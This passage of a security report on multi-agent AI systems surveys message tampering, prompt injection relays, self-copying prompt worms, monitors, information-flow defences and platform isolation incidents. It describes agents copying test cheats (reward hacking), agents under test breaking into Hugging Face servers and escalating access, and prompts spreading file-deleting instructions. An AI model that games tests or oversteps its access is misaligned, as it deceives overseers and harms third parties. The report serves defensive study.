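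Yan and colleagues trained a small language model to plan these edits. A search program tried different sequences of changes on simulated groups of agents, and another model estimated how much damage each change would do. They then trained the planner to be more likely to choose the more damaging changes. The planner could also leave a message unchanged. In one physics problem, it altered numerical relationships in the first two rounds and did nothing in the third. By then the agents had built on the errors, and they agreed on a wrong answer.

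The main tests used agents running on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, and covered six sets of research, programming and multiple-choice tasks. A separate model inspected every message for tampering, and the stealthiness score reflects how well the attack avoided detection.

| Layout | MAST success | MAST stealthiness | 2025 attack, success | 2025 attack, stealthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (all agents discuss) | 72–88% | 68–82% | 58–77% | 34–49% |
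| Chain | 75–91% | 68–78% | 70–82% | 30–45% |
| Hierarchy | 77–95% | 68–83% | 48–74% | 30–47% |

The last two columns give results for the version of He and colleagues' attack that aims for a specific change, averaged over three levels of persuasiveness. MAST did better on both measures in almost every case. But part of its lead in success may come from how Yan and colleagues counted it. MAST sets its own goal for each task and succeeds if that goal appears in the final output, so it can choose something achievable, while the older attack had fixed goals.

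Without training, MAST's success rate fell to between 32% and 36%. When Yan and colleagues replaced the Llama agents with GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAST still succeeded 63% to 86% of the time. They call the drops from switching models marginal, although the largest was about 18 percentage points.

### No layout is reliably safe

The tree was one of the more resistant layouts in the first study, but MAST succeeded most often in the similar hierarchical layout on five of its six sets of tasks. A third study conflicts with the first even more sharply. Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, rebuilt the original attack from its published description and ran it on agents using Gemma 4 31B. When the goal was to change multiple-choice answers on AutoGen, the attack succeeded least often in the chain (20.1%) and most often in the complete layout (83.7%). On Camel, the same attack succeeded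 89.8% of the time in the chain and 1.4% in the tree.

These studies used different models, questions and attack instructions, any of which could explain the reversal. A company therefore has no good reason to expect that rearranging its agents will protect them, and it needs a way to detect altered messages in any layout.

### Signing the message itself

An end-to-end signature covers a message from its original sender to its final receiver, however many connections lie between them. Backman and colleagues' standard, which the IETF published in February 2024, does this for messages sent over HTTP, the protocol that web services use. For the chair quote, it could work as follows:

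1. The supplier's software computes a hash of the quote and puts it in a header, a labelled field that accompanies the message.
2. It selects the parts to sign, such as that hash, the destination address, the creation time and the expiry time, and writes them in a fixed form *b*.
3. It computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *b*) with the supplier's private key, then attaches *s* and a list of the signed parts.
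4. The purchasing company's software rebuilds *b* from the message it received and verifies *s* with the supplier's public key.
5. It hashes the quote and compares the result with the signed hash.

If the gateway changes €140 to €190, the comparison in step 5 fails. If it also replaces the hash in the header, *b* changes and step 4 fails. The gateway cannot make a new valid signature because it does not have the supplier's private key.

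Signatures under the standard do not cover the body of a message directly, so the hash in step 1 is essential. If a developer signed only the address and the times, a gateway could replace the whole quote without invalidating the signature. The receiver must therefore require every signature to cover a specified list of parts, and reject unsigned messages.

Gateways often make harmless changes, such as reordering headers or adding their own, and the fixed form in step 2 allows for many of these. But a gateway that converts the quote to another format will break the signature, and the receiver cannot tell conversion from tampering, so the gateway would have to pass on the signed original as well. If a quote may sit in a queue for days, signing the document itself is simpler, because the queue may not preserve the headers.

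The gateway can still read the price in a signed quote unless the supplier also encrypts the quote so that only the purchasing company can decrypt it. A signed message can also be unsafe to follow, because a compromised agent can sign a harmful message with its own valid key.

### Sequence numbers and replayed messages

An expiry time limits how long a gateway can replay a signed message. To let the receiver detect replays before then, the sender can number its messages and include each number in the signed part. The receiver stores the highest number *n* it has accepted in the conversation and accepts only message *n* + 1 next.

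Suppose message 7 offers chairs at €140 and message 8 withdraws the offer. If the gateway repeats message 7 after message 8, the receiver rejects it as old. If the gateway drops message 8, the receiver detects the gap when message 9 arrives. But if message 8 was the last in the conversation, the receiver has no later number to detect the loss from. The purchasing agent should therefore ask the supplier to confirm the offer before it orders.

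The signed part must also name the conversation and the intended receiver. Otherwise, someone could copy message 7 from one negotiation into another where message 7 is due next. The receiver must also save its message counter, because an agent that restarts from zero would accept the whole old conversation again.

### The burden of keys

With shared-key authentication codes, every pair of agents needs its own secret to prevent agents from impersonating one another. Fifty agents that all talk to one another would need 1,225 secrets (50 × 49 ÷ 2). With signatures, they would need 50 private keys, one each, and every agent would need a trustworthy copy of the other 49 public keys.

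Someone still has to create, store and replace those keys, and revoke any that are stolen. Lun and colleagues consider this a serious burden when different organisations run the agents, and they note that agent systems are prone to leaking the contents of their models' inputs. The standard way to protect a private key from such leaks is to keep it in a separate signing program and never put it in the model's input. A prompt injection might still cause the agent to request a signature on a bad message, but it could not extract the key.

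On a single platform, the operator can issue and replace keys automatically. Between firms, the hardest part is confirming who owns each key, which a company has already done if it verifies a supplier's signed agent card.

### Protecting a router when the provider does not sign

An agent can check a message's signature only if the sender signed it. According to Liu and colleagues, no model provider enforced cryptographic integrity between its model and the customer as of April 2026, so an agent receiving a model's responses through a router had no signature to check.

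Xie and colleagues propose protecting the router instead. In their system, AEGIS, the connection ends inside a hardware enclave, a part of the processor that the computer's owner cannot read or modify. Before sending anything confidential, the agent's software requests a signed hash of the program running in the enclave and compares it with the hash of a reviewed version. That program only passes messages along. The rest of the router still handles logins and billing but has no access to their text.

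Every attack that Xie and colleagues tried worked on an ordinary router, and AEGIS blocked them all. AEGIS added about six milliseconds per request. The router's owner can still see the length and timing of messages. The design also depends on sound enclave hardware and a competent review of the program. When the researchers planted ten security flaws in the code, one AI coding agent found all ten and another found eight.

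### How MIRROR uses five routes

MIRROR, which Lun and colleagues designed, detects tampering without signing keys by sending a message over several routes and comparing what arrives. A route might be a particular gateway, broker or network path. With five routes, the procedure is:

1. The sending agent writes its message once. Its software adds a sequence number and the time, puts everything in a fixed form *m* and computes the hash H(*m*).
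2. Three routes carry *m* and H(*m*). The other two carry only H(*m*), which is 32 bytes long.
3. The receiver waits for a limited time and counts how many routes delivered each hash. A route that delivers nothing adds no vote, but the receiver still needs three votes.
4. If at least three routes delivered the same hash, the receiver takes the message from any route whose copy matches it. Otherwise, it rejects the message.

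More generally, with *k* = 2*t* + 1 routes, *t* + 1 carry the full message and *t* carry only the hash. The winning hash needs more than *k*/2 votes.

The hash involves no secret, so anyone who changes a message can compute a matching hash for the new version. MIRROR's protection therefore comes from the vote. The hash makes voting efficient. It also prevents a compromised route from attaching a false message to the winning hash, because finding a second message with the same hash is infeasible.

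The result depends on how many routes the attacker controls and what they do with them:

| Situation | Votes for the genuine hash | Votes for the false hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compromised routes send the same false message | 3 | 2 | Receiver accepts the genuine message |
| The same, but one sound route fails | 2 | 2 | Receiver rejects both |
| Three compromised routes send the same false message | 2 | 3 | Receiver accepts the false message |
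| Three compromised routes send nothing | 2 | 0 | Receiver rejects the message |

With two compromised routes, the receiver can always recover the genuine message because at least one of the three full copies travels by a sound route. With three, the attacker can either forge the message or block it. The second row shows that ordinary faults reduce the safety margin just as attacks do. If *c* routes are compromised and *f* others have failed, the genuine message gets through only when *c* + *f* < *k*/2.

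### Five routes through three providers

An attacker who breaks into one provider may gain control of every route that runs through it. If all five routes use the same provider, a single break-in defeats MIRROR. If the routes are split two, two and one among three providers, breaking into one provider gives the attacker at most two routes, and the receiver still accepts the genuine message. Breaking into any two providers gives the attacker at least 2 + 1 = 3 routes, enough to forge a message.

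The company must therefore ensure that no single provider carries a majority of the routes. Counting each provider's routes is easy, but two providers may secretly rent the same infrastructure. If the provider with one route depends on the same data centre as a provider with two, a break-in there could compromise three of the five routes, and the 2, 2 and 1 arrangement would offer no protection.

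Sending the full quote over three routes also makes it less confidential. More intermediaries can read it than if the supplier had used one gateway, unless the supplier encrypts it separately.

### What MIRROR's tests show

Lun and colleagues compared MIRROR with two alternatives, using no defence and using a language model to judge content and block what looked suspicious. They used multiple-choice questions and two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, on two frameworks and four layouts. The attack success rates below are averages over the layouts, and MIRROR's are for attacks on fewer than half of its routes.

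| Tasks and framework | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, MIRROR | Harmless outputs blocked by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, AutoGen | 60.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiple choice, Camel | 30.2% | 0% | 10.2% |
| MBPP, AutoGen | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MBPP, Camel | 27.5% | 0% | 44.2% |
| HumanEval, AutoGen | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| HumanEval, Camel | 37.0% | 0% | 40.9% |

The judge also reduced attack success to nearly zero, but on Camel it did so partly by blocking a lot of harmless work. It blocked no harmless work on AutoGen, so the 44.2% figure is a worst case rather than a typical result of using a judge.

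In a separate test on MetaGPT with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack succeeded on 90% of HumanEval tasks and every MBPP task when the system had no defense. MIRROR reduced both rates to zero without using extra model tokens. The judge stopped only some attacks and used 35 times as many tokens as the undefended system. MIRROR uses more bandwidth, and the receiver may have to wait for slow routes, but Lun and colleagues did not measure the delay.

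MIRROR's 0% attack success rates are guaranteed if fewer than half the routes are compromised and its other assumptions hold, because a false hash then cannot win the vote, whatever the message contains. When the attacker controlled three or more of the five routes, the success rate rose to 100%. Lun and colleagues acknowledge that both results follow from the design. The tests usefully show that the software counts votes correctly, but they provide little evidence about whether real routes would meet the assumptions.

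The experiments could not test that, because all five routes were simulated and shared one backend. MIRROR guarantees nothing in a real deployment set up this way, with all five routes running through one provider. The shared backend also prevented the ordinary mismatches and failures that might cause MIRROR to reject genuine messages. The attacker did not try to exploit the step that puts messages in a fixed form, which Lun and colleagues consider the most promising target.

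Lun and colleagues did not include signatures in the same tests. They accept that signatures give a stronger guarantee, since a signature reveals tampering even when the attacker controls every route, and they recommend signatures wherever a key management system already exists. MIRROR is most useful to firms that cannot set up such a system but can find routes that fail independently. The purchasing company and its regular supplier are unlikely to be in that position, because arranging five routes through three providers would probably take more work than exchanging two public keys.

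## What if a genuine message carries a harmful instruction?

After verifying a message's signature, an agent still has to decide whether to act on the contents, and a language model can get that decision wrong. The best-tested protection keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. On one benchmark, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9% to zero but made the agents less useful.

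### How a signed quote can mislead

A signed quote like the earlier one could have an instruction hidden in its delivery notes that tells the purchasing agent to pay a deposit into a new account. If an attacker took over the supplier's agent and wrote that instruction, the supplier can withdraw the agent's key once it discovers the break-in.

But an honest agent could send the same sentence, for example if it had copied the delivery notes from a manufacturer's web page where somebody else had hidden the instruction. Withdrawing the supplier's key would then cut off an honest firm and leave the instruction on the web page.

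In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues built a relay of this kind from three agents. One read a database of job applicants, a coordinating agent summarised the result, and a third sent the summary to a colleague on Slack. Each agent ran CaMeL, a defence that keeps text from tools away from the model that plans the agent's actions. The researchers planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

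The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to the next. The purchasing agent would make the same mistake if it pasted the supplier's delivery notes into a request to the finance agent.

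A harmful instruction can also arrive in pieces that look harmless. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) put a trigger phrase in the user's request and altered the hidden standing instructions of one remote agent. They counted the attack as successful if that agent then printed a marker word. With both pieces in place, the attack succeeded in 23% to 33% of trials on average, depending on the model. After they searched for the best placement of each piece, the success rate rose to between 60% and 65%. Five guard models, which inspect one message at a time, became much worse at detecting the attack after the search.

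Arif and colleagues also ran trials with neither piece and with each piece alone. For each model, the altered instructions alone set off the behaviour in 20% to 50% of trials in at least one arrangement of agents, although they describe the separate pieces as almost harmless. Their search also adjusted how strongly the trigger drew a request towards the compromised agent, which a real attacker may be unable to control.

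### Tracing an attack from entry to damage

Yang and colleagues, whose review separates external, user-level, member and infrastructure attackers, follow each attack from the attacker's position, through one or more interactions, to a failure of the whole system. They distinguish six kinds of interaction:

- admission, when a user, an agent or outside data enters the system;
- message transfer between agents;
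- state propagation, when an agent saves something that affects a later step or another agent;
- authority transfer and action, when an agent delegates work or uses a tool;
- collective commitment, when several agents' outputs become one decision;
- detection and intervention, when a monitor observes or blocks something.

In the relayed quote example, an external attacker hid a sentence on the manufacturer's page. The sentence enters the system when the supplier's agent reads the page, travels to the purchasing agent in the signed quote, and gains authority when the purchasing agent asks the finance agent to pay. Yang and colleagues call this a transitive authorisation failure, meaning that an instruction or permission has passed between agents and taken effect outside its original purpose. The signature protects only the message transfer, so a stricter signature check would not stop the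 payment.

Yang and colleagues found eight recurring paths in the works they reviewed. The examples here apply them to the purchasing company.

| Path | Example |
|---|---|
| Acceptable inputs become harmful in combination | A phrase in the manager's request sets off hidden instructions in a supplier's agent |
| Influence spreads or outlasts its source | A false note enters a shared supplier file, and every buyer's agent reads it |
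| The attacker changes routes or roles | Quotes go to an agent that approves them without checking |
| Agents manipulate a group decision | Two suppliers' agents secretly coordinate their bids |
| Other agents or stored data shift an agent's goal | The agent gradually starts to favour fast delivery over the price limit |
| Private information leaks between agents | A shared summary reveals one supplier's bid to another |
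| Delegated work gains authority it should not have | A sentence in a quote becomes a payment request |
| One agent disrupts a shared resource | A flood of requests stops the approval agent from working |

There is much less direct evidence for goal shifting and disruption of shared resources than for the other paths. An attack can also follow several paths at once. If the company cleaned every quote before the finance agent saw it, the hidden sentence might still reach the agent through the supplier file. Yang and colleagues add that stopping the spread doesn't repair damage already done, and that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention.

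### Does the failure need several agents?

A group of agents can fail for reasons unrelated to the group. Yang and colleagues' test for this is to remove the relation between the agents and see whether the failure remains. To apply this test to the quote, researchers would give one agent the same text, tools and permissions, then count how often it paid the deposit.

If the lone agent paid as often as the group, the group inherited the agent's weakness. If both paid but the group paid more often, interaction amplified the weakness, and if only the group paid, combining the agents created it. A single agent can't collude, so to study collusion between two suppliers' agents, the researchers would keep both agents and change the relation between them, perhaps by cutting their link.

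Redesigning the messages between agents does little to fix a weakness that each agent has by itself, so the remedy depends on whether the weakness lies in the individual agents or in how they interact. Few evaluations test this. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of the 21 that studied effects a single-agent comparison could settle, six made the comparison. Of the 36 that studied effects without a meaningful single-agent version, 12 varied the relation being studied. Some works studied both kinds of effect. Arif and colleagues' four conditions are a good example of the test, even if their separate pieces were less harmless than they claimed.

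### Prompts that copy themselves

A self-spreading prompt instructs the agent that reads it to pass it on. Morris II, an early example, showed that such prompts could spread through applications built on language models. Lee and Tiwari (2024) introduced Prompt Infection, in which a malicious prompt copies itself from agent to agent in a group. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that crossed between different agent frameworks in production use. It needed no human action because it travelled in files that agents saved and later read back.

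*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rewrite self-spreading prompts over many generations, keeping the versions that spread best. In one setting, six agents shared a coding project and one started out infected. A prompt promoting AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but failed to spread among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, such as a love of whales.

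In a second setting, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their saved files. Each prompt now contained an instruction to take one of four actions, ranging from writing an advertisement to deleting a user's files. Papadopoulos and colleagues found prompts that spread for all four. An infected agent passed its prompt on in 55% of meetings if it had saved the text in the file that supplies its standing instructions, but in only 17% if it had saved it elsewhere.

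Let *p* be the chance of infection per meeting and *n* the number of uninfected agents that each infected agent meets. The infection tends to grow when

*n* × *p* > 1

At 55%, an agent has to meet more than 1.8 others on average for the instruction to keep spreading, so two are enough. At 17%, an agent has to meet about six. Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions should therefore slow the spread considerably.

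Adding a one-paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas to those instructions stopped the spread almost completely, even when the researchers evolved new prompts to overcome it. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked at Moltbook, a social network for agents, and found several attempts at self-spreading prompts but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

A warning may be less useful when the message doesn't look suspicious. *Thought Virus* biased one agent towards a concept using text with no apparent connection to the concept. The bias weakened as it passed through a network of six agents but did not disappear.

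### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Harmful behaviour can also spread by imitation, with no outside attacker. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with roughly 12,000 different agents, or 20,111 if each agent is counted again in every round.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Agents were not allowed to write code specially to pass the tests and had to report any task they could not complete. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted each submission.

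Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of this gap could come from the problems themselves, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat will probably lead its teammates to cheat too. Vaid controlled for that by planting the records. One accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in about four-fifths of the trials, and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat.

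Even in teams that started with an empty record, where no one had planted a cheat, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated when they received that sentence.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Timing affected how well warnings worked. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the cheat.

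Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But the task made a large difference. Agents in networks given a second problem cheated in none of their 3,055 submissions.

The same model seldom cheated alone, so interaction clearly amplified the cheating by Yang and colleagues' test. The worked example may have contributed more than the presence of a teammate. All of the agents copied an accepted cheat when it came from a teammate, and 86% still copied it when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt.

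A company's purchasing agents might behave similarly. If one agent split an order in two to get under the €3,000 limit and the finance system accepted both halves, the others could find the workaround in a shared log. This is speculation, because Vaid tested only programming tasks.

### Source labels and information-flow rules

Telling a model where a message came from gives little protection by itself. Lee and Tiwari tagged each message as coming from another agent, which cut the success of their attack by only 5%, although tags worked better with other defences. In Motwani's memory tests, too, labels became reliable only when software enforced them.

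Information-flow control turns labels into rules. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced a system called FIDES, every piece of data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. If the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* inherits the stricter label on each count. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) writes this as

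ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

where ⊔, the "join", chooses untrusted over trusted and secret over public.

Suppose the purchasing agent compares the manager's spending limit, which is trusted and secret, with a quote that is untrusted and public. The result is untrusted and secret. Software checks these labels before each tool call. An integrity rule stops the result from triggering a payment, and a confidentiality rule stops the agent from sending it to anyone who isn't allowed to see the limit. *Flowsh* (2026) discusses a looser policy that allows a call if it satisfies either rule. The agent could then reveal a secret to an outsider, but only if no untrusted data had influenced the decision.

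Marking everything the model writes after reading a quote as untrusted would block every order, as would the privilege rule that David C recommends. Some systems avoid this by tracking each value separately or running the model several times to see which inputs affect the result. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), both methods slow agents down substantially.

Tracking can also miss influence that involves no copying. A supplier's message might describe a rival as unreliable and lead the agent to order from someone other than that rival, yet the order would contain none of the supplier's words. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that looks for this kind of influence in paraphrases, decisions and memories. It traced such influence much better than FIDES in 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. But NeuroTaint works offline,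 so it can help an investigator reconstruct a bad payment but cannot block one.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out a subtler gap in CaMeL, whose tracking does not mark a value that the program could have changed but didn't. Suppose a program starts with "supplier approved: yes" and changes this to "no" if the quote mentions a missing certificate. If the certificate is missing but the quote doesn't mention it, the value stays "yes" and CaMeL still treats it as trusted, although the quote determined the result.

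### Fixed formats and separate planning

A fixed message format limits the instructions a message can carry. The company could accept only a product code, a quantity, a price and a delivery date, and have a program reject everything else. A price field that accepts only numbers cannot hold a sentence about a new bank account. It can still hold a false price, though. The company would also lose useful remarks that have no field, such as a warning that the chairs need assembly.

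When an agent needs free text, CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request, but not the untrusted text, and writes a program of tool calls. A second model reads the untrusted text and returns values for the program to use, but cannot call tools itself. An instruction hidden in the text can therefore distort those values but not add steps to the program.

This arrangement failed in the three-agent relay because the coordinating agent mixed the data into its next request. Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request one channel for instructions and another for data. The purchasing agent's planner could write "check this deposit against the order" in the instruction channel, and its software would send the quote through the data channel. The finance agent's planner would read the instruction but not the quote.

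Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on MultiAgentDojo, a set of tasks and injection attacks for groups of agents.

| Protection | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from protecting each agent separately. The benchmark's attacks seldom exploited the gap between agents, but an attacker who knew the design would target it. Multi-CaMeL made the agents less useful, though the loss was smaller for more capable models and modest for the strongest. One likely reason is that a planner has to prepare for the contents of a document it cannot read.

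The 0.0% also excludes some attacks. An altered quote could still cause the reading model to return the wrong account number, which the program would pass unchanged to the payment tool. CaMeL can block such payments with rules about which data may go where, but Peters-Gill and colleagues switched those rules off to isolate the effect of separate planning. Their method also assumes that one agent calls another as a tool, so it does not automatically cover agents that negotiate as equals.

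*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a less complete defense against a broader set of attacks. Injections through 14 routes into a six-agent system succeeded 31.2% of the time. Four changes to the system's architecture reduced that to 4.2%.

### Monitoring agents

A monitoring agent reads the messages that other agents exchange and flags suspicious ones. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) describes a monitor that reports to a coordinator, which can isolate the sender. The monitor can block messages if it sits beside one agent or at a gateway, but this delays them. It can also listen to the whole conversation without causing a delay, but then it flags messages only after delivery.

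Gosmar and Dahl tested monitors on 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages, all written by another model.

| Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless messages flagged | Average or typical time per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four text patterns | 130 | 50 | Under 0.1 milliseconds |
| Qwen3 8B | 217 | 11 | 5.6 seconds |
| Gemma 4 12B | 419 | 57 | 9.5 seconds |
| Gemma 4 12B with text patterns | 419 | 84 | 9.5 seconds |

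Adding the text patterns to Gemma caught no further attacks and produced 27 more false alarms. Qwen's poor result came largely from its alarm threshold. With a threshold set using half of the messages, Qwen caught 184 of the 267 attacks in the other half, up from 106, while its false alarms rose only from four to ten.

False alarms become a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 messages are attacks. At Gemma's rates, the monitor would catch about 84 of them and flag about 11,400 harmless messages, or about 136 false alarms for each attack it caught. The true number of false alarms might be lower, because Gosmar and Dahl chose difficult harmless messages, including some that quoted attacks. The language-model judge in the MIRROR tests also blocked a lot of harmless work on one framework.

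Some patterns appear only over a whole conversation. In a separate test, a simple check for bursts and repetition caught 40 of 50 hostile conversations. It also flagged 25 of 50 harmless ones, including every conversation in which someone repeated a question for a legitimate reason. A purchasing agent that asks several times whether the chairs have shipped could look like an attacker.

Vaid's reviewer caught almost every cheat, but the rejected code stayed where other agents could read it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the record would stop the cheats from spreading. A monitor that can block messages should withhold a hostile quote from other agents instead of forwarding it with a warning.

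### Trained resistance or outside limits?

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in a quote, or they can use ordinary software to limit what the agent does after reading the quote. Training works in situations for which nobody has written a rule, and it doesn't require the company to divide every task into a plan and data. It has also had good results. The models in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests resisted about 87% of the attacks without CaMeL, and Claude Opus 5.5's refusal to copy a cheat shows that a model can keep to its instructions even when its teammates' record rewards breaking them.

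*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) objects that training gives no formal guarantee and that an attacker can keep changing the text until something works. Good behaviour in one setting also may not carry over to another. GPT-5.4 resisted the AI-supremacy prompt in the coding team, but when agents met in pairs, it was roughly as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 to prompts that demanded an action. Vaid cites experiments by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, the reverse of what Vaid's own results might suggest. The purchasing company also has no say in how a supplier trains its agent.

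A limit enforced outside the model doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If the payment program accepts only account numbers that a person has confirmed, no wording in a supplier's quote can add a new one. But somebody has to foresee the harmful action and make sure every payment goes through the check. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that unsafe behaviour can come from "influence, not content alone". A rule about account numbers, for example, won't stop a message from unfairly turning the agent against a rival supplier.

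The cheating Vaid describes is particularly hard to prevent with outside limits. The agents used tools they had permission to use and read a record that their own system had produced, which an information-flow system might well label as trusted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which is also an outside limit but checks the quality of the work instead of its source.

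The case for outside limits is stronger for payments, because a single mistake can be expensive and a program can easily check the account and the amount. Training is more useful for judgements that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a supplier's explanation for a late delivery makes sense.

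## How are agents and users on one platform kept apart?

Platforms separate their tenants (the customers, teams and users whose agents run side by side) with sandboxes, separate identities, network rules and short-lived credentials. Anything the tenants still share can weaken that separation. In the incidents that Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face dealt with in 2026, a single permission, link or shared service gave access to much more than anyone had intended.

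### What tenants share

The purchasing agent may run on the same machine as a rival company's agent, and it shares a lot with its own company's other agents.

| Shared resource | What can go wrong | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | One agent's code reads another's files or memory | A sandbox for each agent |
| Credentials | One login opens everybody's data, and nobody can tell which agent used it | A separate identity for each agent, with credentials that expire quickly |
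| Storage | One tenant reads or changes another's files | Access rules for each identity, or separate stores |
| Network | A compromised agent reaches internal services or sends data out | Rules that block every destination not on a list |
| Logs | An agent erases the traces of what it did | Logs that agents cannot edit |

Sandboxes vary in strength. A container gives each agent its own files and processes. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in it can let an agent escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape harder, but it starts more slowly and needs more memory.

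Short-lived credentials do little against an attacker who still controls the agent, because the attacker can simply request the next one.

### One edit permission on Google's platform

Dialogflow CX is a Google Cloud service for building customer-service chatbots, or agents. Developers can add their own Python code to an agent in "Code Blocks", which Google runs. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026), a report by a security company, explains that all the agents in one Google Cloud project ran their Code Blocks in the same environment. Code from any agent could overwrite the file that ran all the agents' Code Blocks.

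An attacker with permission to edit one agent could therefore take over the others, read their conversations and make them send any message, such as a request to log in again. If the purchasing company had kept its purchasing agent and public help-desk bot in the same project, and both used Code Blocks, a contractor allowed to edit the bot could have taken over the purchasing agent.

A project normally belongs to one customer, so the flaw did not let strangers cross from one company to another. The attacker had to be an insider or have a stolen developer account (The Hacker News, 2026). Varonis also found that the environment could connect freely to the internet, even when the customer had set up a perimeter to keep data in. It found, too, that the environment gave out credentials for one of Google's own accounts, though that account had few privileges.

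Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June. Neither company knows of any real attack, but one could have been missed because the customers' logs did not record the overwritten file, and an attacker could restore the original Code Block afterwards so that the console looked normal. Google told Axios that "no customer action is required" (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, 2026). Varonis writes that both companies recommend checking past edits for anything suspicious, which seems the better advice since those edits did leave traces.

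Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a related weakness in Google's Vertex AI. The team compromised one agent that had default permissions and gained privileged access to data in the customer's project, as well as to restricted images and source code in a Google-owned project. Google revised its documentation in response to explain which accounts and resources the platform uses. Customers still have to replace the defaults by giving each agent its own identity with only the permissions it needs.

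### One link to ChatGPT's agent builder

OpenAI's Workspace Agents let employees describe an agent in ordinary language and have a builder set it up. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes a link containing an attacker's instructions, which the builder carried out as soon as a logged-in employee clicked it. The builder could connect a new agent to the email, files and chat that the employee had already authorised, switch off approval requests, and schedule the agent to keep running. The agent would continue following the attacker's instructions even after the employee closed the page.

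Zenity Labs, the company's research team, traces the flaw to two design choices. The builder treated text in a link as a command without asking the user to confirm it. It also let that text change security settings, so malicious instructions could change the approval requirements meant to stop a rogue agent.

Zenity Labs reported the problem on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. But if the builder still accepts changes to approval settings in ordinary language, a prompt injection from another source might have the same effect. A safer builder would let only a person change those settings, on a separate page, and would give each new agent its own limited access instead of everything the employee can reach.

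### How agents got into Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets that anyone can upload, and its servers automatically open uploaded datasets to process them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks used this to break into the servers, looking for material that would help them pass the test. They uploaded a dataset that attacked the machine that opened it, whereas poisoned training data harms a model later trained on it.

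Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before anyone had publicly identified the agents, gives the outline:

1. A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the processing software, which let the intruder run code on a worker, one of the machines that handle datasets.
2. From there the intruder gained control of the underlying server and collected credentials for cloud services and internal clusters (groups of machines managed together).
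3. Those credentials opened several more clusters over a weekend.

According to OpenAI's own August report, its agents ran code on 41 workers, downloaded four private code repositories, and went from a single worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A worker that opens strangers' files is the machine most likely to be compromised, so it should hold no credentials that work anywhere else. These workers held such credentials, and some of those the agents took were temporary but evidently lasted long enough to be used.

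Separation held in at least one case. The agents also broke into an application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had full control inside that customer's container but did not compromise Modal's own platform.

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. It had not finished checking whether customers were affected. It later found that the intruder had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced the credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters may run.

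### What "no evidence of tampering" leaves open

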